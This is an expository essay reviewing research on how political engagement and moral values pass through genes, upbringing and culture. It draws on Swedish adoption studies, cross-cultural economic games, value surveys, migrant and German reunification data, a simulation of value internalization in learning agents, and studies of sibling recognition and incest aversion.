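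One vote is a noisy sign of how inclined someone is to vote, because people fall ill or go on holiday. Lindgren and Oskarsson (2022), in *The Perpetuity of the Past*, show why this matters by following voting across up to four generations. If parents' and children's voting correlates at 0.3 and nothing else connects the generations, grandparents and grandchildren should correlate at only 0.3² = 0.09. The real correlations with grandparents and great-grandparents were considerably larger than this kind of extrapolation predicts. One explanation, which Lindgren and Oskarsson take from the economic historian Gregory Clark, is that families pass on an underlying inclination more faithfully than they pass on the act of voting. Let ρ be the correlation between a person's inclination and actual voting, and λ the correlation between parents' and children's inclinations. Then

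parent and child: ρ²λ

grandparent and grandchild: ρ²λ²

With ρ² = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, the first correlation is 0.30 and the second is 0.18, twice the simple forecast. Parents' and children's inclinations correlate at 0.6, so a study of single votes would understate that correlation by half.

Lindgren and Oskarsson found evidence that both genes and upbringing contribute to this persistence. They studied adoptees, who can't have inherited genes from their adoptive grandparents, and people born after their grandparents died, who can't have learned from them in person. Those grandparents could still have influenced them indirectly by raising their parents. Grandparents' voting also mattered more when the parents didn't vote, so a grandparent can partly make up for the example missing at home.

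### Standing for office

Running for office takes more effort than voting, so it is better evidence that someone cares about politics, or at least about power. *It Runs in the Family* (Oskarsson, Dawes and Lindgren, 2017) compared 10,141 adoptees with almost two million other people, all born between 1960 and 1980, across ten Swedish elections from 1982 to 2014. More than 80 per cent of the candidacies were for municipal councils, so most of these candidates were not seeking national power.

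Among people who grew up with their biological parents, 2.27 per cent stood for election at least once. Having a parent who had stood raised the probability by 5.4 percentage points. For adoptees, having a birth parent who had stood raised it by 3.5 points, and having an adoptive parent who had stood raised it by 3.4. If the two effects are additive and adoptees are otherwise like everyone else, the effects should sum to the 5.4 points found for people raised by their biological parents. They sum to 6.9, but chance could explain the difference.

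The match between 3.5 and 3.4 is less precise than it looks. Fewer than 400 of the known birth parents had ever stood for office, so the pre-birth estimate rests on only about a dozen extra candidates among their children. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 6 points.

The researchers also tested how candidacy might pass from parents to children. Swedish men born in those years took cognitive tests at military conscription, where psychologists also rated qualities such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Men with higher cognitive ability were more likely to stand for office, but allowing for both measures left the pre-birth effect among men unchanged at 5.1 points. These abilities were therefore not the main inherited traits that led adoptees into politics. Inherited differences in reward, such as greater enjoyment of status or argument,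 are one remaining possibility, but nobody has measured them in these adoptees.

Education didn't explain the post-birth effect either, since the effect barely changed when the researchers controlled for the schooling of the adoptive parents and the child. They found some evidence that parents act as role models. An adoptive mother who had stood for office raised her daughter's chance of standing by 6.4 percentage points and her son's by 2.6, while an adoptive father who had stood raised the chance by about 3 points for either. These differences among adoptees could have been due to chance, but in the much larger group of non-adoptive families, the link between mothers and daughters was clearly the strongest.

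Oskarsson and his co-authors find it hard to reconcile their post-birth effect with twin studies, which attribute little or none of the variation in political participation to the shared environment. Much of the conflict may arise because the adoption estimate is a slope, whereas twin studies estimate shares of variance. Between 7 and 11 per cent of adoptees had an adoptive parent who had stood for office. An increase of 3.4 percentage points for so few people accounts for only about 0.3 per cent of the variation in who stands. Twin researchers usually model an underlying inclination instead of the yes-or-no outcome, but on that scale the figure is still only about 1 per cent, which a twin study would almost certainly miss. The conflict is smaller for attitudes. Pooled twin data put the shared environment's share of the variation at 0.18, and Edwards and colleagues cite Willoughby's results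 as evidence that part of this comes from parents passing on their political values.

### Political engagement in the Minnesota families

In a 2025 paper, political scientists used the regression with b₂ and b₃ to compare adoptive and biological families in the Minnesota project. Parents and their adult children reported on a five-point scale how often they voted, contacted politicians and attended local government meetings. They also rated how strongly they agreed that every citizen has a responsibility to stay informed and vote, a belief that is closer to a value than the three activities are.

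The estimated pre-birth effect was much larger than the post-birth effect for three of the four measures, all except attending meetings. The pre-birth effect was significant at the 5 per cent level only for civic duty, and at the 10 per cent level for contacting politicians. None of the post-birth effects was significant. Eight independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about a third of the time, so the result for civic duty could easily be due to chance. The researchers call the findings suggestive but too noisy to establish that pre-birth effects are larger than post-birth ones.

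The Minnesota results for voting don't contradict the Swedish ones. The Minnesota sample was small and its members reported their own turnout, which people tend to exaggerate, whereas the Swedish researchers had official records for thousands of adoptees. The balance between biological and adoptive parents' influence could also differ between countries. For now, the Swedish estimates deserve much more weight.

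### Placement, the womb and the range of homes

Selective placement can distort these estimates considerably. In the obedience example, suppose the true post-birth effect is 0.1 and the true pre-birth effect is 0.2, but birth and adoptive parents' scores correlate modestly, at 0.2. A study without data on birth parents would then estimate b₂ as 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.14, and b₃ as 0.30 − 0.14 = 0.16. The post-birth effect would look almost as large as the pre-birth effect, when it is really half as large.

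Swedish social workers probably did some matching of children to adoptive parents who resembled their birth parents. The researchers had data on both the birth and adoptive parents, so they could adjust for matching on candidacy and on many other traits, such as education. Their estimates for candidacy hardly changed when they did this, or when they looked only at adoptees whose birth and adoptive parents lived in different counties. In Minnesota, agencies usually knew little about the birth parents of children from abroad, which made matching difficult.

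Children are usually adopted a few months after birth. In Sweden, most reached their new homes between 3 and 12 months old. Babies are very unlikely to learn political behaviour in that time, but poor care could affect their temperament. If poor care were more common among the children of politically inactive birth parents, its results would look like a pre-birth effect. So would the results of an adoptee learning that her birth mother was a councillor and being inspired to follow her, but few Swedish adoptees asked for their records.

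Conditions in the womb are harder to separate from genes, because birth mothers supply both. Comparing birth mothers with birth fathers, who supply only genes, helps. In the candidacy study, having a birth father who had stood for office raised an adoptee's chance of standing by 5.7 points, while having a birth mother who had stood raised it by only 1.4. A strong effect of the womb would produce the opposite pattern. This favours genes, but the evidence is weak, because the difference could be random and the records identify far fewer birth fathers than birth mothers.

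Adoptive homes also tend to be comfortable. In the Swedish data, 59 per cent of adoptive fathers had white-collar jobs, compared with 32 per cent of known birth fathers. If adoptive parents' attitudes had only half the usual spread and their influence were linear, b₂ would be unaffected, but the home would account for only a quarter as much of the variance. If the homes that affect children most are violent or extremely poor, b₂ would also miss much of their influence. Oskarsson and his co-authors reweighted the adoptees to make their birth and adoptive parents more like other Swedish parents, and the estimates barely changed. But reweighting can't add the kinds of home that agencies reject. Byrnes excludes such homes from his argument, so their absence matters less for testing it than for judging how far environment can change people's values.

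Like twin studies, these comparisons cover only one society. Children who moved from South Korea to Minnesota experienced a large change of culture, but b₂ and b₃ would not reflect any effect this change had on all of them equally. To measure such an effect, researchers would have to compare the adoptees with similar people who grew up in South Korea.

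## Values across societies and after migration

Comparing whole societies can reveal effects of culture that adoption studies within one society miss. It is also a rough version of the fixed-reward experiment, because newborns everywhere presumably have much the same reward circuitry but grow up in very different surroundings. Differences in their adult values are therefore probably due to environment, while similarities could come from either the circuitry or something all societies have in common.

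The weak point in comparing societies is the assumption that their newborns have similar reward circuitry. Most human genetic variation lies within populations rather than between them, but this leaves room for small average differences, and nobody has measured reward circuitry across enough societies to rule these out. Reward circuitry can also change after birth, as in Byrnes's examples of fighting mice and salt-deprived rats, so a hungry childhood might alter what an adult finds rewarding. The most useful comparisons are therefore ones where genes can hardly explain the result, such as between neighbours who intermarry or within the same country forty years apart.

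### Sharing money in 15 small-scale societies

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money with another. If the second player accepts, both get their shares. If she refuses, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a proposer who also cared only about money and expected this would offer as little as possible. University students instead offer 40 to 45 per cent on average, and they refuse offers of 20 per cent about half the time.

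Nearly all the early players were students, so it wasn't clear whether their generosity reflected human nature or their upbringing. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The players were anonymous to each other, played once, and divided at least a day's wages. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga, who farm in the Peruvian Amazon, to 58 per cent in Lamalera, a whaling community in Indonesia.

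Refusals varied just as much. More than three-quarters of Machiguenga offers were below 30 per cent, but recipients refused only one of these. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half about as often as lower ones. People in every society departed at least partly from how they would have played if they cared only about money.

Some of these patterns resemble everyday life. When a Lamalera crew brings in a large catch, one person carefully divides it among the crew, the sailmaker and other members of the community. Among the Au and Gnau, accepting a large gift puts the receiver in the giver's debt and lowers her status, so people often turn such gifts down. The Hadza of Tanzania share meat but complain about it, and hunters sometimes wait until dark to sneak it into their shelters. In the game, the Hadza made low offers and refused almost a quarter of them. Shard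 theory would predict this, since behaviour that others reward in everyday life should also appear in a game that resembles it.

Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies on two features of their economies. One is how much people depend on cooperating with non-relatives. The other combines how much they trade in markets with how large and politically complex their communities are. The best-fitting equation was

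average offer (per cent) = 26.1 + 2.1 × cooperation rank + 1.2 × market index

and the two features explained 47 per cent of the variance between the societies' average offers. If all one knew was that people everywhere have the same reward circuitry, one would have to forecast the same offer for every society. The best such forecast is the average across the 15 societies, about 39 per cent.

| Society | Cooperation rank | Market index | Offer from the equation | Actual average offer |
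|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga | 1 | 4.5 | 34% | 26% |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 1 | 2.75 | 32% | 37% |
| Hadza | 4 | 1.25 | 36% | 33% |
| Shona (Zimbabwe) | 1 | 10 | 40% | 44% |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 6 | 5 | 45% | 48% |
| Lamalera | 7 | 9 | 52% | 58% |

For Lamalera, the equation is off by 6 points and the single forecast by 19. For the Tsimane, the single forecast is more accurate. The comparison favors the equation, however, because the researchers fitted it to these same offers. The rankings also depend on the fieldworkers' judgement. Causation could also run the other way, if people who readily share find it easier to build markets.

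Genetic differences are unlikely to explain some of the gaps. The Achuar and Quichua of one Ecuadorian community often marry each other, but Achuar proposers offered 43 per cent on average and Quichua proposers 25. The experimenter paired players at random, so both groups faced the same chance of refusal. In Chile, Mapuche farmers and their non-Mapuche neighbours have intermarried for over a century, but in one game the Mapuche contributed about a third of their money to a common fund and their neighbours 58 per cent. The samples were small, with around 15 proposers in each Ecuadorian group and 12 players in each Chilean group, so the true gaps could be much smaller.

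A proposer may also make a generous offer for a selfish reason, the fear of refusal. The *dictator game* removes this reason, since the second player has to take whatever she gets. The Orma of Kenya, the Hadza and the Tsimane still gave away 31, 20 and 32 per cent of the stake, or 60 to 86 per cent of what they offered in the ultimatum game. Most of their generosity therefore didn't depend on the threat of refusal. It could still have been a habit from daily life, where people who don't share suffer for it.

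### Punishing people who cooperate

Societies may differ even when all the participants are students. Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran one experiment in 16 cities with 1,120 undergraduates of similar age and social class. In groups of four, each player received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a group project. Each contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so the contributor lost a net 0.6 while the group received 1.6 in total. Each player finished with 20 tokens if nobody contributed and 32 if everyone contributed everything. Groups played ten rounds this way and ten in which players, after seeing the contributions, could pay one token to remove three from another player.

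Without punishment, average contributions ranged from 4.9 tokens in Melbourne to 11.5 in Copenhagen, and they fell over time almost everywhere. With punishment, they ranged from 5.7 in Athens to 18 in Boston. Athens and Melbourne had similar averages without punishment, at 6.4 and 4.9, but when players could punish each other, Melbourne's average rose to 14.1 and Athens's fell to 5.7.

The difference was mostly due to whom people punished. In every city, students punished those who contributed less than they did, and the cities differed only slightly in how harshly. But in some cities, students also punished people who contributed as much as they did or more. This *antisocial punishment* was most common in Muscat and least common in Boston, and people contributed less in cities where there was more of it (rank correlation −0.90). It was also more severe in countries where people were more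 tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker.

Revenge seems to be part of the explanation. Across the cities as a whole, students who had lost tokens to punishment in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next. This fits Byrnes's picture of shared drives that attach to different things. Resentment of free riders and a desire for revenge may be nearly universal, while experience determines whether someone who loses tokens feels ashamed or wronged.

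The range from 5.7 to 18 tokens probably exaggerates how much the students' values differed, because being punished for generosity would teach almost anyone to be less generous, and a small initial difference could grow a lot in ten rounds. But in cities where students later did more antisocial punishing, they contributed less even in the first round, before anyone had been punished. They must have brought different values, or at least different expectations, from outside the laboratory.

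### Four decades of surveys

Forty years is too short for evolution to change a population's reward circuitry noticeably. If a country's values change a lot in that time, the environment is almost certainly the main reason, unless immigration has changed who lives there. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, looked for such changes in World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For each of 40 values, they calculated each country's average answer and how widely the averages varied between countries.

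Countries grew further apart on 27 of the 40 values, and diverged most on tolerance and obedience. The spread of national averages rose by 141 per cent for whether homosexuality is justifiable, and by 42 per cent for whether obedience is an important quality in children. In each country's first survey on the obedience question, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis chose obedience. In the most recent surveys, 18 per cent of Australians and 49 per cent of Pakistanis did. Someone who knew only the two populations' reward circuitry could not have predicted this reversal.

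Rising wealth doesn't explain the changes by itself. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, but acceptance of homosexuality rose more in Canada, from an average of 0.49 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, than in Hong Kong, where it rose from 0.29 to 0.44. Over about the same period, the share of people in Hong Kong who named responsibility as an important quality in children rose from 19 to 52 per cent, while in Canada it fell slightly.

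The divergence has slowed in recent years, and a different set of 40 questions might have shown less of it. Some people may also have changed what they were willing to tell an interviewer without changing their values. Even so, the changes in Australia and Pakistan are hard to dismiss, but a twin study in either country could easily have failed to detect them.

### Values that most societies share

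Researchers who looked for similarities between societies' values found many. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) asked people to rate several dozen values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance), and grouped the answers into ten types. In representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, people on average rated *benevolence* highest (being helpful, honest and loyal to those close to them, for example). *Self-direction* and *universalism* (concern for everyone's welfare) tied for second. After these came, in order, security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, tradition and power.

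Most nations came close to this ranking. Each nation's ratings had an average correlation of 0.92 with the mean ratings of the others, and schoolteachers in 56 nations and students in 54 gave similar figures. The main exceptions were samples of black Africans, who put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little importance. Their ratings closely matched those of other African samples, so this seems to be a real alternative ranking and not just noise, although a few of the African samples gave unreliable answers.

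Much of the ranking may appear early in life. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* reports that 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 already ranked values much as adults do. By that age, though, children have often been told to be kind and not to boss others around, so they may have learned this ranking. The study also covered no countries in Africa or Asia, only Germany, Italy, Poland, Bulgaria, the United States and New Zealand.

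Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, approached the question through anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies, which Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity* puts at more than 600 sources. They looked for moral judgments about seven kinds of behaviour:

- helping family
- helping one's group
- returning favours and injuries
- being brave
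- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed goods fairly
- respecting other people's property

The judgments were all positive. Most of the seven appeared in most of the societies, and they appeared equally often in every region of the world.

Whitehouse describes one apparent exception, a society that seemed to approve of a certain kind of stealing (quoted in Godfrey 2024, *Universals of Morality (without God)*). Whitehouse explains that this stealing was a courageous way to assert dominance, so bravery had taken priority over property. The theory allows for this because, according to Curry and colleagues, people will condemn a form of cooperation only when it gets in the way of a greater one. But that makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any custom that breaks one of the seven rules can be said to serve another. The theory also leaves room for serious moral disagreement. Two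 societies that both think it is good to help family might still disagree about whether a man should lie in court to protect his brother.

Neither study shows that the shared values come directly from innate reward. Schwartz and Bardi think the ranking reflects partly human nature and partly what a society needs to function. Parents and leaders everywhere have reason to encourage kindness and discourage the pursuit of power, because a group whose members put power first would have trouble staying together. Curry and his co-authors similarly call morality a collection of both biological and cultural solutions to problems that everyone faces. Because the problems of living together are the same everywhere, they could shape values as the fixed rules of chess shape AlphaZero's strategies. Some of the shared values may have innate mechanisms of their own, as incest avoidance probably does, but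 agreement between societies can't show which ones.

### How averages can agree while norms differ

The shared ranking can hold even as Australia and Pakistan move apart. For example, suppose people in two societies rate how much they care about three things, and the average ratings are as follows.

| | Kindness | Obedience | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 4.9 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Society B | 4.7 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

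Societies A and B rank kindness, obedience and power in the same order, and their ratings correlate at 0.93, about as well as real nations' ratings do. The correlation is high mainly because almost everyone prefers kindness to power. But if individual ratings of obedience follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each society, the average person in B cares more about obedience than 76 per cent of people in A.

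Small differences in averages can also produce different rules. Suppose parents punish a child for answering back if they rate obedience above 4. Then 42 per cent of parents in A would punish answering back, compared with 69 per cent in B. A child in B therefore grows up where most parents punish it, which may lead her to value obedience more.

If the two societies are the same size, differences between them account for only 11 per cent of the variance in how people rate obedience. Real data look similar. In the ultimatum game, ethnic group explained only about 12 per cent of the variance in individual offers, even though average offers ranged from 26 to 58 per cent across groups. Falk and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, surveyed about 80,000 people in 76 countries on traits such as patience, altruism and trust. They found substantial differences between countries,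 but larger ones within them.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared three large sets of surveys, the broadest of which covered 67 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and concluded that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. Their finding does refute the claim that people in each country share a distinctive set of values, but it doesn't show that culture has little effect, because culture could account for the whole gap between A and B in the example above. Variation within a country isn't necessarily innate either. Twin studies of a single population attribute less than half of the variation in political attitudes to genes.

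Fischer and Schwartz found that only conformity values seemed likely to be both shared within countries and different between them. Conformity also distinguished the African samples from the rest, and obedience was one of the values on which countries diverged most. So the two imaginary towns, which teach children candour or deference, differ in an area where real societies differ too. It would be much harder to find two real towns that differed in whether they taught children to be kind to their families.

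### Immigrants and their children

Differences in values between countries reflect both what people learned while growing up and what suits them where they live now. A Swede may support high taxes because she learned to value equality, or because Swedish public services are good. Studying migrants helps separate these influences, because they grew up in one country and live in another.

Luttmer and Singhal (2011), in *Culture, Context, and the Taste for Redistribution*, studied immigrants in European countries who had answered a question about whether the government should reduce differences in income. They tested how strongly an immigrant's answer depended on the average answer in the country she came from. Write the relationship as

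immigrant's view = a + b × average view in birth country + other influences

where the other influences include the country she now lives in. If immigrants completely adopted local views, b would be 0. If they kept the views of their birth country and were typical of the people there, b would be 1.

The effect of an immigrant's birth country was about as large as that of their household income, and it was stronger among less assimilated immigrants. It also persisted strongly among immigrants' children who grew up in the new country.

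The second generation poses a problem for Byrnes, because if people keep relearning whatever suits them in their present surroundings, one might expect the children of immigrants to share most of their neighbours' views. He could reply that support for redistribution is another exception, like party loyalty. The adoption studies make that reply more plausible, since parents in those studies had a lasting non-genetic influence on political orientation and egalitarianism. Many children of immigrants also grow up among families from the same country, so their surroundings differ from those of other children in the same city.

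Genes are another possible explanation, because parents bring them when they migrate. If populations differed on average in some inherited trait that affects views on redistribution, b would be above 0 even without cultural transmission. The result doesn't require such a genetic difference, but a study of immigrants can't easily rule it out. People who migrate also differ from those who stay, although Luttmer and Singhal argue that selective migration can't easily explain their findings.

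### East and West Germans after reunification

Germany's division comes closer to a clean experiment. The armies that occupied the country in 1945 divided a population that had shared a language and a state, so East and West Germans were unlikely to differ much in their reward circuitry. They then lived under very different economic systems until 1990. In *Good-bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln used surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked whether the state or private individuals should be responsible for people's financial security in, for example, old age, illness or unemployment.

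East Germans wanted a larger role for the state than West Germans did. The difference was especially large among older people, who had spent longer under communism. If innate reward circuitry alone determined these views, we would expect no difference between East and West, let alone one that grew with years spent under communism.

The gap was smaller in 2002 than in 1997. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated from this that it would disappear in one to two generations, or about 20 to 40 years. At a steady pace, the gap would shrink by 2.5 to 5 per cent of its original size each year. If it instead shrank each year by that percentage of what remained, 36 to 60 per cent of it would be left after 20 years. On either assumption, people's views keep adapting after childhood, as Byrnes expects, but slowly enough for an upbringing under communism to affect someone's politics for much of her working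 life.

These rates are rough extrapolations from two surveys five years apart, and an average can change as older people die and younger ones grow up, without anyone changing their mind. East Germany was also poorer after reunification, so some East Germans may have wanted more state support because they were more likely to need it. Millions of people had also left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. If those who left disliked communism most, their departure would have widened the gap between East and West without changing anyone's values.

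### How approval could become a value

Upbringing under communism could affect someone's views years after communism ended only if something she learned persisted without outside reward. An ordinary reinforcement learner that does something only for approval eventually stops doing it once the approval ends. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, propose that people learn to predict what their caregivers would approve of, and then reward themselves accordingly.

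They tested the idea with artificial agents in a grid of 25 squares containing three obstacles and a green square. An agent loses 0.045 points for each step forward and nothing for turning on the spot. The environment gives no reward for reaching the green square, but a simulated caregiver gives the agent 0.4 points each time it gets there. After 6,000 attempts the caregiver leaves. An ordinary agent then quickly stops going to the green square, which is the right response to its rewards, because walking now loses points and earns none.

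The second kind of agent has an additional neural network. While the caregiver is present, this network learns to predict the caregiver's reward from the agent's situation and action. Once the caregiver leaves, its predictions take the place of that reward. The agent's total reward is

U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

where Rₑ is the cost of moving, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ is the network's prediction of it. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when the caregiver is absent. This agent continued to reach the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

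The agent could also keep learning by itself. Agents that had trained with one obstacle faced five after the caregiver left. Those that could reward themselves did better than agents that had stopped learning, and about as well as agents that still had a caregiver. In another version, a boulder blocked a second character's path to its goal. The caregiver rewarded the agent only when that character reached the goal, which required the agent to move the boulder. The agent kept helping after the caregiver left.

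Internalization can also go wrong. When the researchers trained the prediction network on only a twelfth of the data, the agent received more and more internal reward after the caregiver left but reached the green square less often. It had learned to walk in loops that the network mistakenly scored as good. A child who received too little feedback might similarly grow up valuing something her parents never meant to encourage.

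In this model, the built-in reward function includes a penalty for moving, a liking for approval, and a rule for turning past approval into present reward. None of these refers specifically to green squares. A caregiver who preferred blue squares would presumably have produced an agent that went to those instead, so the agent's final values depend on the caregiver as well as on the built-in rule. But Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built the internalizing mechanism into the agent. Their simulation shows that such a mechanism would be enough to preserve learned values, but it doesn't show that people have one.

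The equation also fits migrants poorly. Whenever someone is present to give approval, P is 1 and the agent's internal reward has no effect. An agent that moved in with a new caregiver who liked blue squares would therefore no longer be rewarded for going to green ones, and would switch as fast as it could learn. Immigrants and East Germans changed their views much more slowly than that. To behave like them, the agent would have to keep rewarding itself for what its first caregiver liked while a new one rewarded it for something else.

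## Innate drives that take their target from experience

Some innate drives depend much less on experience for their target than a liking for approval does. One way to compare drives is by how much you would need to know about an animal's life to predict what it ends up wanting.

At one extreme, a drive *fixes its object*. Animals raised in very different ways all come to want the same thing, so it is enough to know what kind of animal it is. Other drives fix *a rule for acquiring an object*. The young chick's habit of following large moving things is one such rule, so if you know what moved about nearby, you can predict what the chick will treat as its parent. A drive can also *leave its object open*, as the liking for approval does. To predict what a child will value, you would then need a long record of what people praised. If T is the target of the drive and E is the environment,

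fixed object: T is the same in every ordinary E

acquisition rule: T = g(cue), where g is innate and the cue is one or two facts about E

open object: T depends on a great deal of E

The boundary between a rule and an open object is blurry, because a rule could use many cues. But two drives that both depend on experience can differ greatly in how predictable their results are.

### Marriages between children raised together

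In 1891 the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that people develop an aversion to sex with anyone they lived closely with from early childhood. Those people are usually siblings, so the aversion would prevent most inbreeding without the brain having to detect anyone's genes. But siblings also grow up hearing that incest is wrong, so researchers can't tell from ordinary families whether the aversion comes from living together or from being taught. They have therefore looked for unrelated children who grew up together.

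Wolf (1970), in *Childhood Association and Sexual Attraction*, used Taiwan's household registers to compare two kinds of marriage. In *minor* marriages, which many families arranged, the groom's parents had adopted a small girl to be their son's future wife. According to Science News' *Mother and Child Disunion*, the family considered her a daughter-in-law from the day she arrived, even if she was only a month or two old, and held the wedding soon after both children reached puberty. In *major* marriages, the bride and groom first met on their wedding day. Women in minor marriages had fewer children than women in major ones and were more likely to divorce their husbands or avoid them in favour of other men.

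Wolf eventually studied more than 14,000 marriages. Shor and Simchai summarise his results in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* (2009), though they doubt his conclusions. Major marriages produced 25 per cent more children than minor marriages, which were 2.5 times as likely to end in divorce. The younger a wife was when her husband's family adopted her, the fewer children she had and the more likely she was to divorce. The effect was strongest for girls adopted before the age of three.

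Minor marriages had low status, and some families treated the adopted girls harshly, so the wives may have had other reasons to resent their husbands. Low status doesn't easily explain why age at adoption mattered, because a girl adopted at six also entered a low-status marriage. Harsh treatment might explain it, since a girl adopted as a baby would have endured more of it. Another critic, Read, argues that families raised the two children as brother and sister and told them otherwise only when the marriage was near. If so, the ordinary incest taboo could have put them off the marriage, perhaps most of all when the girl had arrived too young to remember another home.

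Shor and Simchai also object to the word "aversion". If major marriages produced 25 per cent more children, minor marriages produced 80 per cent as many, which was still more than four per family. They think this suggests reduced attraction at most. However, the number of births is a poor measure of what a couple felt, because these families arranged the marriages and expected grandchildren. A couple might have had four children despite a strong aversion.

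### The kibbutz evidence

Until the 1980s, most Israeli kibbutzim, which are collective farming communities, raised children in same-age groups. The children ate, studied and slept in a communal house and saw their parents for two to four hours each afternoon. In the 1970s the anthropologist Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 married couples from 211 kibbutzim. Only 14 couples, or 0.5 per cent, came from the same peer group, and none of those had spent all of their first six years together. Shepher had calculated an expected rate of about 4 per cent. He concluded that growing up together had made the children sexually averse to one another.

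The expected figure is open to dispute. Shor (2015), in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*, cites a reanalysis by Hartung, who found that the number of marriages was close to chance after accounting for the other partners available. Most people from kibbutzim met new people in the army before they married. Marriage is also a demanding test of attraction, since people don't marry most of those who attract them.

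Shepher also believed that the kibbutz had no taboo on such marriages and that parents even preferred them. If so, the low marriage rate would be much easier to attribute to an innate rule. But Shor reports that Shepher's only evidence for parental approval was a joking remark, while several other researchers described strong disapproval of sexual relationships within the group. One of them, Rabin, compared the prohibition to the taboo between brothers and sisters. The low marriage rate could therefore reflect an innate rule, a social rule or both.

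Shor and Simchai tried to measure attraction more directly by interviewing 60 people from 22 kibbutzim about their feelings toward peers they had lived with from birth until at least age six. A third recalled strong attraction to at least one of them, and another fifth recalled moderate attraction. Most of the others described indifference, and only two described aversion. Very few of those who felt attracted had acted on the attraction, and many said they had held back because they didn't want to damage the group.

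These figures count anyone who was attracted to even one peer, so they don't necessarily refute Westermarck. The interviewees had about six peers of the opposite sex on average. If each peer had a 12 per cent chance of attracting a given person, independently of the others, 54 per cent of people would be attracted to at least one, which is almost exactly the proportion in the interviews. We can't tell whether 12 per cent is low without knowing how often the same people were attracted to others of the same age from outside the group. The study is evidence against a rule that eliminates attraction between children raised together, but it can't rule out one that only weakens it.

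In a later survey that Shor reviews, Lieberman and Lobel asked 49 people raised in kibbutzim how they would feel about kissing or having sex with each of their peers. Men who had lived longer with a female peer found the idea less appealing, as Westermarck would predict, but women who had lived longer with a male peer found it more appealing. Participants also rated how wrong various acts were, from 1 (most wrong) to 10 (least wrong). Sex between a brother and sister averaged 3.8, and sex between two kibbutz classmates averaged 8.9.

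Kibbutz children spent far more time with their classmates than with their siblings, so time together can't be the only cause of the aversion. Shor thinks the incest taboo explains the stronger aversion to siblings. Lieberman and Lobel suspect that people exaggerated their disapproval of sibling incest to seem normal. It's also possible that people recognise siblings by some other cue that kibbutz classmates lacked.

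### Two cues to who is a sibling

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, propose that the brain keeps an unconscious estimate, which they call a *kinship index*, of how closely related each familiar person is. A high index makes us more generous toward someone and more averse to sex with them. They argue that the brain's choice of kinship cues must be innate, because it could learn which cues work only if it already knew who its relatives were.

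One theory of how people recognize their siblings proposes two cues. The first is seeing your own mother care for a newborn, which in almost any human society would mean that the baby was your sibling. Only older siblings can use this cue, so younger ones have to rely on the second, which is how long they live with another child while growing up. Suppose a boy of nine watches his mother nurse his new sister, and the family splits up two years later. If the theory is right, he should already feel like her brother, but she will have had only two years to start feeling like his sister.

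This proposal fits Turner's argument that genes can't locate a learned concept such as "sister" in the brain. Genes would only have to build something that responds to who is nearby and who is with the mother. But recognising one's mother and noticing that she is caring for a newborn aren't simple tasks, and nobody has found the circuit that does them.

Lieberman and colleagues tested the proposal on more than 600 people, mostly students. They measured generosity by asking people how many favours they had done for a sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney. They measured disgust by asking people to imagine sexual contact with a sibling, and moral opposition by asking them to rank 19 acts by wrongness, including consensual sex between a brother and sister they didn't know. They then calculated how strongly each answer correlated with the number of years the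 person had lived with their sibling.

| Answer | Correlation with years together, maternal cue absent | Maternal cue present |
|---|---|---|
| Generosity toward the sibling | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust (ranked against other acts) | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust (rated, men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

The number of years people had lived with a sibling mattered only if they had not seen their mother caring for that sibling as a baby. People who had seen this were about as generous and as averse as people who had not seen it but had lived with their sibling for 14 to 18 years. This was true however long they had lived with the sibling.

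Years of living together don't have the same effect for older siblings, although they should if people simply grow fond of those they live with. Fondness also doesn't explain why people who had lived longer with a sibling of the opposite sex condemned incest among people they didn't know more strongly, while those who had lived longer with a sibling of the same sex did not. If stable families just produced stricter children, one would expect more years together to predict harsher judgments of unrelated offences too, but they didn't.

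Another concern is that the group without the maternal cue included step-siblings and others who had lived together only briefly. Years together probably varied more in that group, and a wider range tends to produce higher correlations. The researchers also compared the slopes, meaning how much the answers changed with each extra year. A narrow range shouldn't bias slopes, and they differed significantly between the groups for three of the four measures, all but moral opposition, for which only 74 people had suitable siblings.

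Conscious beliefs about who was related explained much less. Even among people who believed a sibling was adopted or a step-sibling, those who had lived with the sibling longer were more generous to them and more averse to sex with them. An earlier paper, *Does morality have a biological basis?* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2003), also found that among people who grew up with genetically unrelated children, those who had lived with them longer were more opposed to incest.

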